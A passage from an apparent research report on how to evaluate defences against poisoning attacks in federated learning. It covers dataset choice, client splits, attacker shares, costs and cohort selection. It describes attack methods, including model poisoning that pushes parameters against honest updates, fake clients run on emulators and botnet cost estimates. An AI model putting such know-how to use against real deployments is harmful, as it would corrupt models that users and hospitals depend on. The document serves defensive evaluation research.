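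Texas100 has 67,330 records, each describing one stay in a Texas hospital, so the same patient may appear more than once. Each record has 6,170 features covering things like diagnoses and causes of injury, and its label is the patient's main procedure, out of the 100 most common. Unlike the shopping clusters, these labels have a medical meaning. The natural clients would be hospitals, so the dataset suits cross-silo tests better than simulations of phones.

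### Text and photographs sorted by user

The Stack Overflow dataset contains text from the programming site, grouped by user. Khan and colleagues report 342,477 users and 135,818,730 training examples, or about 397 per user. This is close to the average of 400 sentences per user for the 2019 model behind Gboard, Google's keyboard. The usual tasks are predicting the next word and a question's tags. For next-word prediction, Khan and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a 10,000-word vocabulary, the same general type of model as Gboard's.

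LEAF's Reddit dataset has more users but less text from each. It contains comments from December 2017 by 1,660,820 users, who wrote an average of 34 each. Caldas and colleagues reached 13.35% accuracy on it with ordinary federated averaging. Google's Spanish keyboard models have a similar accuracy of 14%, so Reddit gives a more realistic starting accuracy than FEMNIST.

LEAF also includes three other naturally divided datasets, though some of the divisions are odd. Sentiment140 groups tweets by author, but the average author has only 2.4 tweets, and the labels come from emoticons in the tweets. In the Shakespeare set, each client is a speaking role, so one playwright wrote all the clients' data. CelebA groups photographs by the celebrity shown, whereas a phone holds the photographs its owner took, usually of many different people.

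FLAIR avoids that problem. Song, Granqvist and Talwar, all at Apple, built it because they thought existing image datasets failed to capture the scale and variety of real uses. It contains 429,078 images from 51,414 Flickr users. An image can have several labels, and some labels are much rarer than others. However, the average user has only about eight images, and people choose which photographs to put on Flickr.

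FedScale, released in 2022 by a team led from the University of Michigan, contains about 20 datasets of images, speech and text, most of them split according to who produced the data. It also includes records of how fast real phones run and when they are available, which FEMNIST lacks. A tester can use these records to simulate slow phones and missed deadlines.

The table compares the main datasets. For datasets without natural clients, it gives the division into clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues used, if any. The spread is the standard deviation of the number of examples per client, as a percentage of the mean.

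| Dataset | Clients | Mean examples per client | Spread | Type of data | Origin of the partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (LEAF) | 3,550 | 227 | 39% | handwritten characters | writer |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | set by the tester | small photographs | artificial |
| Purchase100 | 5,000 | 37 | set by the tester | shopping histories | artificial |
| Texas100 | set by the tester | set by the tester | set by the tester | hospital stays | artificial |
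| Stack Overflow | 342,477 | 397 | no figure | posts on a programming site | user |
| Reddit | 1,660,820 | 34 | 185% | comments | user |
| Sentiment140 | 660,120 | 2.4 | 195% | tweets | user |
| Shakespeare | 1,129 | 3,743 | 166% | lines from plays | speaking role |
| CelebA | 9,343 | 21 | 36% | photographs of faces | person shown |
| FLAIR | 51,414 | 8 | no figure | photographs | Flickr user |

### What researchers use

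Researchers mostly choose the datasets without natural clients. Flower (2024) counted the datasets used in a large sample of federated-learning papers and found 101 uses of CIFAR-10, 48 of its 100-class version CIFAR-100, 44 of MNIST, and 36 of Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. FEMNIST had 18 uses. The most popular text dataset was Sentiment140, and the most popular audio dataset, a collection of spoken commands, had three uses.

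That count covers federated learning in general. Of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed, 20% used FEMNIST and about 30% relied on MNIST. They write in the abstract that the 30% used MNIST alone, but in the body of the paper they write only that MNIST was the predominant choice. They also found that the defence papers relied exclusively on image classification, although the best-known deployments of federated learning are in keyboards.

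MNIST and FEMNIST both come from the NIST forms, and about half of FEMNIST's images are digits. Success on both is therefore weaker evidence for a defence than success on one handwriting dataset and one text dataset would be.

Convenience probably explains much of this pattern. Flower's copy of FEMNIST is a download of about 200 megabytes, and a researcher can run hundreds of attacks on a small image model in the time one run on Stack Overflow might take. But a simulation can be unrealistic even when its dataset has natural clients. For most of their FEMNIST experiments, Khan and colleagues selected 300 writers and treated them like institutions in a cross-silo system, because one of the defences they were testing needs a history of each client's updates.

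### Matching a dataset to a deployment

For the Spanish keyboard model, Stack Overflow is the closest match in task, type of model and amount of data per person. Its population is about two-fifths the size of the smallest Gboard population in 2023. But its users write public posts in English about programming, which they have time to edit. Reddit is probably closer to everyday language and has a larger population, although one month of comments provides little text per person. A tester could use Stack Overflow for the main experiment and Reddit to check whether the result depends on programmers' vocabulary or on the amount of text per client.

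FLAIR is the best match for a feature that labels the photographs on a phone. FEMNIST resembles the data from a handwriting-recognition feature on a few thousand tablets, and it can also be used for early experiments on how an aggregation rule treats people with unusual data. Texas100 has the right subject matter for a group of hospitals, but all its records come from one state, and hospitals in different countries would differ more in their patients and record-keeping. CIFAR-10 and Purchase100 do not represent any particular deployment and are most useful for checking whether a result from another dataset holds on a different kind of data.

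None of these datasets reaches the scale of the Japanese Gboard model or contains private messages, and people may write to friends quite differently from the way they write in public. None closely resembles Apple's federated tuning, which trains no model. The datasets also don't change in response to the model, whereas a keyboard's suggestions can influence what people type next. If an attacker corrupted those suggestions, some honest users might accept them, and their phones would then train on the attacker's words.

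## Dividing the data among simulated clients

CIFAR-10, MNIST and Purchase100 have no natural clients, so testers have to invent some. Researchers also redivide FEMNIST when they want more clients than it has writers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the way the data is divided determines how similar the clients' updates are. Many defences against poisoning compare updates with one another, so the same defence can look strong or weak depending on the division.

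The simplest method is to shuffle the data and give each client a random share, which makes the clients IID. About half of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used IID clients, although earlier studies had found them easier to defend. Researchers who want non-IID clients usually divide the data using a Dirichlet distribution.

### The Dirichlet split

A Dirichlet split gives each simulated client its own random mix of classes. The tester draws a set of proportions for the client and then fills it with examples in those proportions. The draw comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1. With C classes and the same parameter alpha (α) for each, the probability density of the proportions p₁ to p_C is proportional to

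p₁^(α−1) × p₂^(α−1) × … × p_C^(α−1)

A large alpha makes a client likely to have nearly equal proportions of each class, while an alpha close to 0 puts most of a client's data in a single class. When alpha is 1, every exponent in the Dirichlet density is zero, so all mixes of classes are equally likely.

When alpha is 1, a CIFAR-10 client with 50 photographs has, on average, about 15 from its most common class and roughly 10, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 from the other nine. An even split would give it five from each class.

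One way to summarise this is to ask how often two examples picked at random from the same client belong to the same class. The answer is the average of p₁² + … + p_C². Scott and Cahill (2024), in *Improved Modelling of Federated Datasets using Mixtures-of-Dirichlet-Multinomials*, give the average of each squared proportion, which with equal alphas is (α + 1) / (C(Cα + 1)). Adding up the C terms gives (α + 1) / (Cα + 1). The inverse is the effective number of classes per client:

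effective classes = (Cα + 1) / (α + 1)

A client with 5.5 effective classes is as mixed, by this measure, as one with 5.5 equally common classes. With ten classes, the formula gives these values:

| Alpha | Chance that two examples share a class | Effective classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.8 |

Alpha does not fully determine how the data is split. In some versions, the tester divides each class among the clients in random proportions, so the clients also end up with different amounts of data. A paper should therefore report the spread of client sizes as well as alpha.

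### How uneven alpha 1 is

Shejwalkar and colleagues used alpha 1 on all three of their datasets and called the result "extremely non-iid". That description is hard to defend for CIFAR-10, because the average client's effective number of classes is more than half the maximum. Scott and Cahill list a ten-class Dirichlet distribution with alpha 1 as an example of low heterogeneity. Khan and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 splits with alpha values of 0.1 to 0.5, all of which produce more uneven splits than alpha 1.

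The effect on training is also small. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared Dirichlet splits with random ones on two photograph datasets, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects) and Food101 (101 dishes). Alpha 1 lowered the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and alpha 0.1 lowered it by about 2.5 to 8 points. The experiments used only 5 to 20 clients and started from pretrained models, so the drop in accuracy could be larger with a thousand small clients and an untrained model. A tester who wants an extreme case can set alpha much lower.

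FEMNIST is harder to judge because Shejwalkar and colleagues applied the Dirichlet split to each writer's images separately. The resulting clients differ in handwriting as well as in their mix of characters, and each has very few images.

### Cutting 3,400 writers into 34,000 clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues cut each writer's images into two, five or ten parts, with ten as the default, to bring the number of simulated clients closer to that of a real cross-device system. A larger population also lets a tester simulate rare attackers, since 0.01% of 3,400 clients is only about a third of a client.

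Dividing the training set among simulated clients adds no images, so the average number of images per client is always the size of the training set, here 671,585, divided by the number of clients.

| Parts per writer | Clients | Average images per client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 | 198 |
| 2 | 6,800 | 99 |
| 5 | 17,000 | 40 |
| 10 | 34,000 | 20 |

According to the paper's own list of practical settings, the average client in a cross-device system has 50 to 1,000 examples. The default FEMNIST clients average less than half that minimum. An appendix gives their average as 23.7 images, which would still be too few. That figure equals the 805,263 images in the LEAF version divided by 34,000, so it probably comes from a different version of the dataset.

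The split also leaves each writer's handwriting shared among ten clients. Training lasted 500 rounds with 50 clients in each, or 25,000 places in total. The average client therefore took part 0.7 times, much as a phone might, but the average writer's handwriting was used more than seven times. Two clients with the same handwriting would appear together in only about a quarter of the rounds, so the sharing should rarely affect a defence that works on one round at a time. It matters more over the whole of training, because if an attacker takes over one of these clients, nine honest ones still supply that person's handwriting, whereas a hijacked phone may be the only source of its owner's data.

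A client with 20 images also lacks at least 42 of the 62 classes, however the tester divides the data. If all classes were equally common, a random draw of 20 images would contain only about 17 of them. Much of the unevenness therefore comes from the clients' small size and would exist without the Dirichlet split. This part of the unevenness would shrink if the clients had more data, unlike differences caused by real users' habits.

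The other two datasets have the same constraint. The last column shows the largest number of clients possible with an average of 50 examples per client.

| Dataset | Training examples | Clients used | Average examples per client | Most clients with 50 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 671,585 | 34,000 | 20 | 13,431 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Purchase100 | 187,324 | 5,000 | 37 | 3,746 |

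Only the CIFAR-10 clients fall within the practical range, at its lower end. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider a thousand clients the smallest practical population, so no other number of CIFAR-10 clients would meet both of their conditions. On Purchase100, a client with 37 records can have examples of at most 37 of the 100 classes.

Small clients could make an attack look stronger, because their noisy updates may help a malicious update blend in, or weaker, because each client has little data with which to learn anything unusual. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this by varying the number of clients while an attacker controlled 1% of them, and found no clear overall pattern. On FEMNIST, the amount of data per client made no difference to any of the defences they tested, which still stopped almost all the damage with about 200 images per client. On CIFAR-10 with norm bounding, some attacks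 did less harm when clients had more data, because the honest updates improved and the malicious ones did not. With plain averaging, model poisoning on CIFAR-10 did more harm when clients had more data.

This is reasonable evidence that the small clients did not cause the defences' good results on FEMNIST. But changing the number of parts each writer's data is split into changes both the amount of data per client and the number of clients that share the same handwriting, so the check cannot separate the two effects. A tester can avoid both problems by keeping each writer's data in a single client, but there are then too few clients to simulate very rare attackers. Stack Overflow has enough natural clients that their data does not need to be split.

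### Differences that a label split leaves out

A Dirichlet split controls how often each class appears on a client. Within a class, it assigns examples at random, so one simulated client's sixes come from many different writers. The split therefore doesn't reproduce differences between clients in how people write a six.

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, showed how much this matters by measuring a model on two groups of people. They set aside 20% of the clients, who took no part in training. For the remaining clients, they trained on most of the data and kept the rest for testing. This gives three accuracies: on the training data, on new data from participating clients, and on data from clients that never participated. The participation gap is the difference between the last two:

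participation gap = accuracy on new data from participating clients − accuracy on non-participating clients

If every client's data came from the same distribution, the gap would be zero apart from chance. A positive gap means the model has adapted to the particular people whose data trained it.

Yuan and colleagues divided the EMNIST digits by writer and by a Dirichlet split on the labels. The split by writer produced a clear participation gap, although its labels were fairly even. The Dirichlet split made the labels more uneven but produced almost no gap. A tester who looked only at the labels would have wrongly chosen the Dirichlet split as the harder test of how a model performs on new people.

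The gap appeared in all six of Yuan and colleagues' main experiments. For the CIFAR datasets, they created clients with a method they call semantic partitioning.

| Dataset | Division | Participating clients, new data | Non-participating clients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | writer | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | writer | 86.3% | 85.4% | 0.9 |
| Shakespeare | speaking role | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.3 |
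| Stack Overflow | user | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | semantic | 83.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | semantic | 57.2% | 54.2% | 3.0 |

These gaps are only a few percentage points or less, but the error rate on digits is nearly three times as high for non-participants (1.1%) as for participants (0.4%). The gap is wider among the clients the model serves worst. At the fifth percentile of clients, accuracy on digits was 100% for participants and 91.7% for non-participants. The gap remained when Yuan and colleagues trained a model centrally on the same people's data, so it comes from the data and not from federated averaging. It tended to shrink as more clients took part.

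Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference between label and natural splits to how varied each client's data is. Under a label split, a client's sixes are a random sample of all the sixes, so a modest number of clients together cover nearly every style. Under a natural split, each client has only one writer's style, so it takes many more training clients to cover the full range. To check this, they estimated the entropy of each client's images, a measure of how varied the images are. Label-split clients had higher entropy, as expected, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the paper reports two sets of averages for label-split and natural clients: 48 and 44 nats (a unit of information) in the main text, and 50 and 40 in the appendix.

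A label split makes people who never took part in training statistically interchangeable with those who did, so a test that uses one cannot show whether an attack, or a defence that discards unusual updates, does extra harm to people outside the training group. A test can measure that harm only if its data includes differences between the two groups. Yuan and colleagues did not test attacks, so the gaps they measured do not show how large the harm would be.

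Semantic partitioning is their remedy for datasets without natural clients. For images, it has two stages:

1. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. Within each class, an algorithm sorts the images into as many clusters of similar images as there will be clients.
2. A matching procedure joins each cluster to the most similar cluster from another class, then to one from a third class, and so on. Each resulting chain becomes a client.

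On MNIST, this method makes each client's digits look as if one person wrote them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it restores a participation gap, which the label split had almost removed. However, CIFAR has no real clients to compare with, so nobody can tell whether a gap of 1.7 points is realistic. The method also gives every client a cluster from every class, but a real person may never produce examples of some classes.

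### The same attack under two splits

Khan and colleagues tested directly how the choice of split affects a defence. They compared the Dirichlet split with the Fang split, named after the lead author of a 2020 study of poisoning attacks. For ten classes, the Fang split sorts the clients into ten groups, one for each class. An example goes to the group for its own class with probability b, called the bias, and to each other group with probability (1 − b)/9. The clients within a group then share its examples at random. (Khan and colleagues print the smaller probability as b/9, but the probabilities would then add up to 1 only at a bias of 0.5.)

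At a bias of 0.1, the clients' data is IID. At 0.9, a client with 500 examples has about 450 from one class and five or six from each of the others. The nine or so other clients in its group have nearly the same mix.

The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, divided among 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious. The defence was the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values that clients sent for each parameter, as many at each end as there are attackers, and averages the rest. In their model poisoning attack, the malicious clients estimated which way the honest clients would move each parameter and pushed it the opposite way, by an amount tuned to the defence.

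| Split | Effective classes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, bias 0.1 | 10 | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Fang, bias 0.9 | 1.2 | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, alpha 0.5 | 4.0 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, alpha 0.1 | 1.8 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

At the most uneven settings, the same attack had three times the impact under the Dirichlet split as under the other split. A stronger attack, which also adapts its direction to the data, lowered accuracy under the Dirichlet split to 51%. Accuracy without an attack differed by only 2 points between the two splits, so a researcher could not have used it to predict the difference in impact.

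The effective number of classes does not predict how well the defence works either. Fang clients at a bias of 0.9 are more concentrated on one class than Dirichlet clients at alpha 0.1, yet the defence did better on the Fang clients. Khan and colleagues attribute this to how similar the clients' data is. In the Fang split, every client belongs to a group with almost identical data, so honest updates form clusters. Dirichlet clients each have their own mix of classes, which scatters their updates.

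A small example shows why scatter helps an attacker. Suppose eight honest clients and two attackers each send a value for one parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest values. In both rows below, the honest average is +0.10 and both attackers copy the lowest honest value.

| Honest values | Values left after trimming | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 | +0.09 |
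| −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.3 | −0.07 |

The two attackers can barely move the result when the honest values are close together, but they reverse its sign when those values are scattered, even though each attacker sends only what an honest client also sent. Sending a more extreme value would not help them here, because the rule would drop it and leave the same six values. The damage occurs because the rule drops two high honest values along with the two low ones.

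The split had much less effect on FedRecover, a method that tries to repair a poisoned model afterwards by estimating what the honest clients would have sent. On the same dataset, its accuracy was 7 to 12.6 points lower than without an attack under the Fang split, and 8.2 to 13.3 points lower under the Dirichlet split. Under both splits, it did worse when the clients' data was more uneven. The choice of split can therefore change which of two defences looks better.

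Khan and colleagues recommend the Dirichlet split over the Fang split because they consider it more realistic. Dirichlet clients vary widely in size and in the number of classes they contain, like the clients in several natural datasets, whereas Fang clients are all about the same size. However, this comparison covers only sizes and labels. Yuan and colleagues found that splitting data by label can distribute the labels very unevenly and still not reproduce the differences in style between real people. The varying client sizes might also explain some of the attack's greater impact, since the experiment did not hold them constant.

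### Learning the mix of classes from real devices

Testers usually pick alpha by convention. Scott and Cahill developed a way to estimate it from a deployment's own clients without collecting their data. They wanted realistic simulations for tuning training settings, but security testers need realistic simulations too.

Their simplest estimate reverses the calculation of effective classes. The server needs two averages across clients for one class: its share of a client's data, and the square of that share. The sum of the alphas over all classes is then

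α₀ = (average share − average squared share) / (average squared share − (average share)²)

With ten equally common classes, the average share is 0.1. If the average squared share is 0.055, the formula gives (0.1 − 0.055) / (0.055 − 0.01) = 1, or an alpha of 0.1 for each class.

This is only the starting point, because a single Dirichlet distribution may describe a real population badly. Clients may fall into several types, and small clients look more uneven than they are because of chance. The full model is therefore a mixture of K types. To simulate a client, the tester takes four steps:

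1. Pick a type k with probability τₖ.
2. Draw the client's number of examples, n, from that type's distribution of sizes.
3. Draw the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with that type's own alphas, which may differ from class to class.
4. Draw the n labels at random in those proportions, and fill the client with matching examples from a central dataset.

To fit the model, the server sends its current estimates to a cohort of real clients. Each client counts its labels, calculates the probability that it belongs to each type, and returns a few statistics weighted by those probabilities. The server adds up the statistics and revises its estimates. The new τₖ, for instance, is the cohort's average probability of belonging to type k. The server then repeats the process with the next cohort. It needs only the sums, so the method works with secure aggregation, and an operator can add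 differential privacy. To choose K, the operator fits several values in parallel and keeps the one that best predicts the label counts of clients not used for fitting, or the smallest if several do equally well.

Scott and Cahill judged the simulated clients by whether a model trained on them reached the same accuracy as one trained on the true clients. They repeated the comparison for a range of training settings and averaged the differences.

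| Dataset | Learned mixture | IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 points | 6.6 points |

The CIFAR-10 result is less informative than the FEMNIST one because Scott and Cahill generated the "true" CIFAR-10 clients from the same kind of mixture that they then fitted. On FEMNIST, where the clients are real writers, the learned mixture removed only about half of the error. Scott and Cahill also built simulated clients that copied each writer's label counts exactly, which a real server could not do without seeing private data. These clients did no better than the learned mixture, so the remaining error must come from differences that label counts do not describe, presumably in handwriting most of all.

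An error of 1.6 points is nearly as large as the 2-point impact that Shejwalkar and colleagues reported for data poisoning on FEMNIST. Part of the error may cancel out when the attack's impact is calculated, because the runs with and without the attack used the same simulated clients. Scott and Cahill tested no attacks, so it is unknown how much would cancel out.

The method also has practical limits. Only an operator can run it, although the operator could publish the fitted parameters for outside researchers to use. Text typed on a keyboard has no short list of classes like the ten digits, so someone would first have to choose a feature to count, such as the topic of a message. The statistics also come from phones that an attacker may control, and those phones could send false statistics.

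### Dividing images by appearance

Siomos and colleagues developed a way to split data without labels. They describe any split by how it represents each example and how it assigns the represented examples to clients. In a Dirichlet label split, the representation is just the label. They propose two alternatives for images.

Geometric partitioning represents each image by the output of a large pretrained vision network and groups similar images into clusters, one for each client. Semantic partitioning, which differs from Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name, uses language models to describe every image by criteria such as main object, scene or lighting. Each client's preferences for each criterion are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, and an image is most likely to go to a client whose preferences it matches on every criterion.

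Neither method needs a single label per image, so both also work for tasks where a label split is impossible, such as outlining the objects in a photograph. Geometric partitioning made training much harder than a label split did. On Tiny ImageNet with ten clients, accuracy was 74.6% with a random division, 71.6% with a Dirichlet label split at alpha 0.1, and 64.8% with geometric partitioning.

The choice of split also changed which training method looked best. Siomos and colleagues compared seven federated training methods, none of them designed as a defence. When training began from random parameters, FedSAM ranked last under the label split and first under the geometric one, and the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.57). If the split affects rankings of ordinary training methods this much, researchers have little reason to assume that rankings of defences are unaffected.

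Harder clients are not necessarily more realistic. Siomos and colleagues checked this directly on FEMNIST by comparing its natural writers with the same number of geometric clients. They used three measures, with higher values meaning greater differences between clients.

| Measure | Natural writers | Geometric clients |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in label frequencies | 0.130 | 0.643 |
| Difference in image features | 0.043 | 0.465 |
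| Share of an image's nearest neighbours on the same client | 0.127 | 0.654 |

The geometric clients differ from one another roughly five to eleven times as much as real writers do. If updates that vary more between clients help attackers, a defence that fails on geometric clients might still work on real ones. But on a set of skin photographs from six sources, the natural clients differed more in their labels than the geometric ones did (0.115 against 0.028), so the method can either overstate or understate the differences between real clients.

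Siomos and colleagues acknowledge that their splits may not resemble any particular deployment. Their training experiments used 5 to 20 clients, which is closer to a group of hospitals than to a population of phones. The experiments included no attackers and covered only images, so the method does not yet help with keyboard data. They also did not establish whether the clusters capture differences between cameras and sensors, which could matter for photographs from different models of phone.

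## Setting the number of attackers and how often they take part

After dividing the data, a tester has to choose the compromised share M, the percentage of all clients that the attacker controls. A simulation needs at least one compromised client, so the smallest share it can represent is 1/N, where N is the total number of clients.

| Simulated clients | N | Smallest share | Attackers at 0.1% | Attackers at 0.01% |
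|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients from any dataset | 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, usual division | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| FEMNIST, one client per writer | 3,400 | 0.03% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| Purchase100, usual division | 5,000 | 0.02% | 5 | 0.5 |
| FEMNIST, ten clients per writer | 34,000 | 0.003% | 34 | 3.4 |
| Stack Overflow | 342,477 | 0.0003% | 342 | 34 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues report results for model poisoning with 0.01% of clients as attackers on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase100, but by default only their FEMNIST setup, with 34,000 clients, has enough for that share to equal at least one attacker. On CIFAR-10 it would be a tenth of a client. Perhaps they drew attackers at random in each round with a probability of 0.01%, which gives the right average but no fixed group of attackers. A fixed group on CIFAR-10 would require at least 10,000 clients, with no more than five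 photographs each on average.

When only a few clients are compromised, the result can also depend on which ones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) simulated an attacker who controlled one of 1,000 CIFAR-10 clients. That client had no photographs from three of the ten classes and only one photograph of an aeroplane. Another client would have given the attacker different data, so a tester should repeat the experiment with different clients compromised.

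### What an attacker can afford

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker controls at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Earlier studies of untargeted poisoning assumed the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of clients, usually with 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues limit data poisoners to 100 times the average client's data, or 2,000 images on FEMNIST, where clients average 20. If the server weighted updates by the number of examples, one such attacker would have 67% of the weight in a cohort of 50, but only 2% in a cohort of 5,000. In their main experiments, they exceeded this limit, using 20,000 poisoned images on FEMNIST, about 1,000 times the average. They tested the effect of smaller amounts separately.

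The main argument for assuming a low share of attackers is the cost of controlling many devices. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove the operating system's restrictions, rent an existing botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade security software and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the training software changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with such a botnet could use it for bank fraud or ransomware instead. They think an insider at the app's developer is more likely to reach a double-digit share, but an insider could probably control the server as well.

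The comparison with fraud is weaker for attackers who are not after quick money. The same paper suggests that a company might poison a competitor's model to gain an advantage. Such a company would not be choosing between poisoning and ransomware.

A more general problem is that the costs depend on the number of phones, while the limits are percentages. The table applies the $25 price to Gboard's smallest language population in 2023 and to all Gboard installations.

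| Share | Portuguese model, 830,000 phones | All of Gboard, about 1 billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 83 phones, $2,075 | 100,000 phones, $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 830 phones, $20,750 | 1 million phones, $25 million |
| 1% | 8,300 phones, $207,500 | 10 million phones, $250 million |
| 10% | 83,000 phones, $2.1 million | 100 million phones, $2.5 billion |

These figures cover only the hardware, so the full cost would be higher. Even so, a limit of 0.01% looks too strict for the Portuguese model, where it corresponds to about $2,000 worth of phones.

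Chen and colleagues consider it practical for attackers to make up 1 to 10% of clients. They accept that large botnets are expensive but give no calculation to support this range. Its lower end is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning and 100 times their limit for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 clients, so the smallest share they could have tested was 1%, or one client. Their range is plausible for a small language model, at least at the lower end, but not for a population of a billion. For a particular deployment, a tester can estimate how many phones an attacker could obtain and divide by the population.

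### Fake clients

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) agree that compromising a large share of genuine clients is too expensive, but consider fake clients practical. They suggest an attacker could simulate smartphones on a laptop with Android emulators, and mention Google's next-word prediction as a possible target.

Their default experiment adds 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. They report this as 20%, which is the ratio of fake to genuine clients, but the fakes make up 16.7% of all clients (240/1,440). A tester who compares results across papers has to check which definition each paper uses. The number of fakes is small because the simulated population is small. The same ratio for the Portuguese keyboard model would require 166,000 fake phones, probably far more than one laptop could run.

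Mozaffari and colleagues estimate costs for a botnet of devices such as traffic cameras and routers. They assume that each hijacked device costs $1 and that 1% of the devices run the target application and hold real data for it. A compromised client therefore costs $100, because the attacker has to buy 100 devices to find one. A fake client costs $1, because any device can serve as one. To control 10% of the clients on FEMNIST, which has 3,400 real clients, an attacker would pay $34,000 for 340 compromised clients or $378 for 378 fake ones. The attacker needs more fake clients because they add to the total number of clients.

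An attacker can also combine the two methods by compromising a few clients, training an image generator on their data and giving the generated images to fake clients. In one CIFAR-10 test where attackers made up 20% of clients, 5 compromised clients and 244 fake ones lowered accuracy to 11.5%. Using 200 compromised clients lowered it to 10.6%, while using fake clients with no real data lowered it only to 32.8%. By the same cost estimates, the mixed attack would cost $500 and compromising 200 clients would cost $20,000.

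Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients because they assume that production systems block them. If an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, they argue, the provider should fix its checks on devices before deploying federated learning. This is sensible advice, but some providers may not have followed it. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody can add large numbers of fake clients to Gboard or Siri, but they think applications built on third-party software may be vulnerable.

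The realistic share of attackers depends partly on whether the deployment verifies devices. Google and Apple both do, so tests that assume fake devices are a poor basis for estimating the risk to their keyboards. A test with 10% fake devices is reasonable for a service that accepts any device that registers.

### The case for testing stronger attackers

A tester may want to simulate more attackers than a deployment is likely to face, because nobody knows the real number. Some defences also have to be set for a particular number of attackers. For example, if the trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values, and three attackers send huge values, one of those huge values stays in the average.

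Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove a general version of this. ("Byzantine" clients are ones that may send anything.) They consider a defence set to tolerate g attackers among n clients when there are really f. If g is smaller than f, the error can be arbitrarily large. If g is at least f, the best possible guarantee on the squared error is proportional to

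g / (n − f − g)

With 50 clients and one actual attacker, the guaranteed bound is about 16 times larger for a defence set to tolerate twelve attackers (12/37) than for a defence set to tolerate one (1/48). Preparing for 25% attackers therefore protects against there being more attackers than expected, but it can reduce accuracy when attackers are rare.

High shares of attackers are also useful for comparing defences. In the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, every defence tested limited the loss to one percentage point or less at realistic shares, so those tests could not show which was best. A test at 10% is more likely to reveal differences between the defences, although they might rank differently at 0.1%.

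Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that earlier researchers drew conclusions about production systems from worst-case analyses. That objection applies to the conclusions more than to the tests. A defence that fails when 25% of clients are malicious has a weakness worth knowing about, but this does not show that Gboard is at risk.

### How often a cohort contains an attacker

The compromised share alone does not determine how often attackers take part. If the server selects n clients at random from a much larger population, the chance that a round contains at least one attacker is

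1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

With M at 0.01% and n at 50, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Over 500 rounds, attackers are selected an average of 500 × 50 × 0.0001 = 2.5 times. With a cohort of 5,000, which is closer to Gboard's 6,500, at least one attacker is present in 39% of rounds, and the average rises to 250 selections.

| Compromised share | n = 25 | n = 50 | n = 5,000 |
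|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 22% | 39% | nearly 100% |

With an average of 2.5 selections, results also vary from run to run. In about 8% of runs of 500 rounds, the server never selects an attacker, and in about 11% it selects attackers five times or more. A single run at this setting could easily be misleading, so a tester should repeat it many times with different random selections.

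With plain averaging, the frequency of attacks matters greatly because nothing limits the size of an update. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model poisoner who multiplies an update by 10²⁰, and they say that being selected once is enough to ruin the model and prevent further learning. Dividing such an update by a cohort of 5,000 instead of 50 makes no practical difference.

The timing of that first selection affects the measured damage because they define attack impact using the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. With a cohort of 50, the first attacker arrives after 200 rounds on average, by which time the model may already have learned most of what it can, and the later collapse does not lower its highest accuracy. With a cohort of 5,000, the first attacker arrives after two or three rounds on average, when the model has learned almost nothing.

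Their conclusion that plain averaging is robust to model poisoning at 0.01% therefore depends heavily on the small cohort. Elsewhere in the paper, they say some defences would be too slow because production cohorts can reach 5,000. The same concern could apply to Gboard's older system, where a model poisoner might have been able to skip the clipping.

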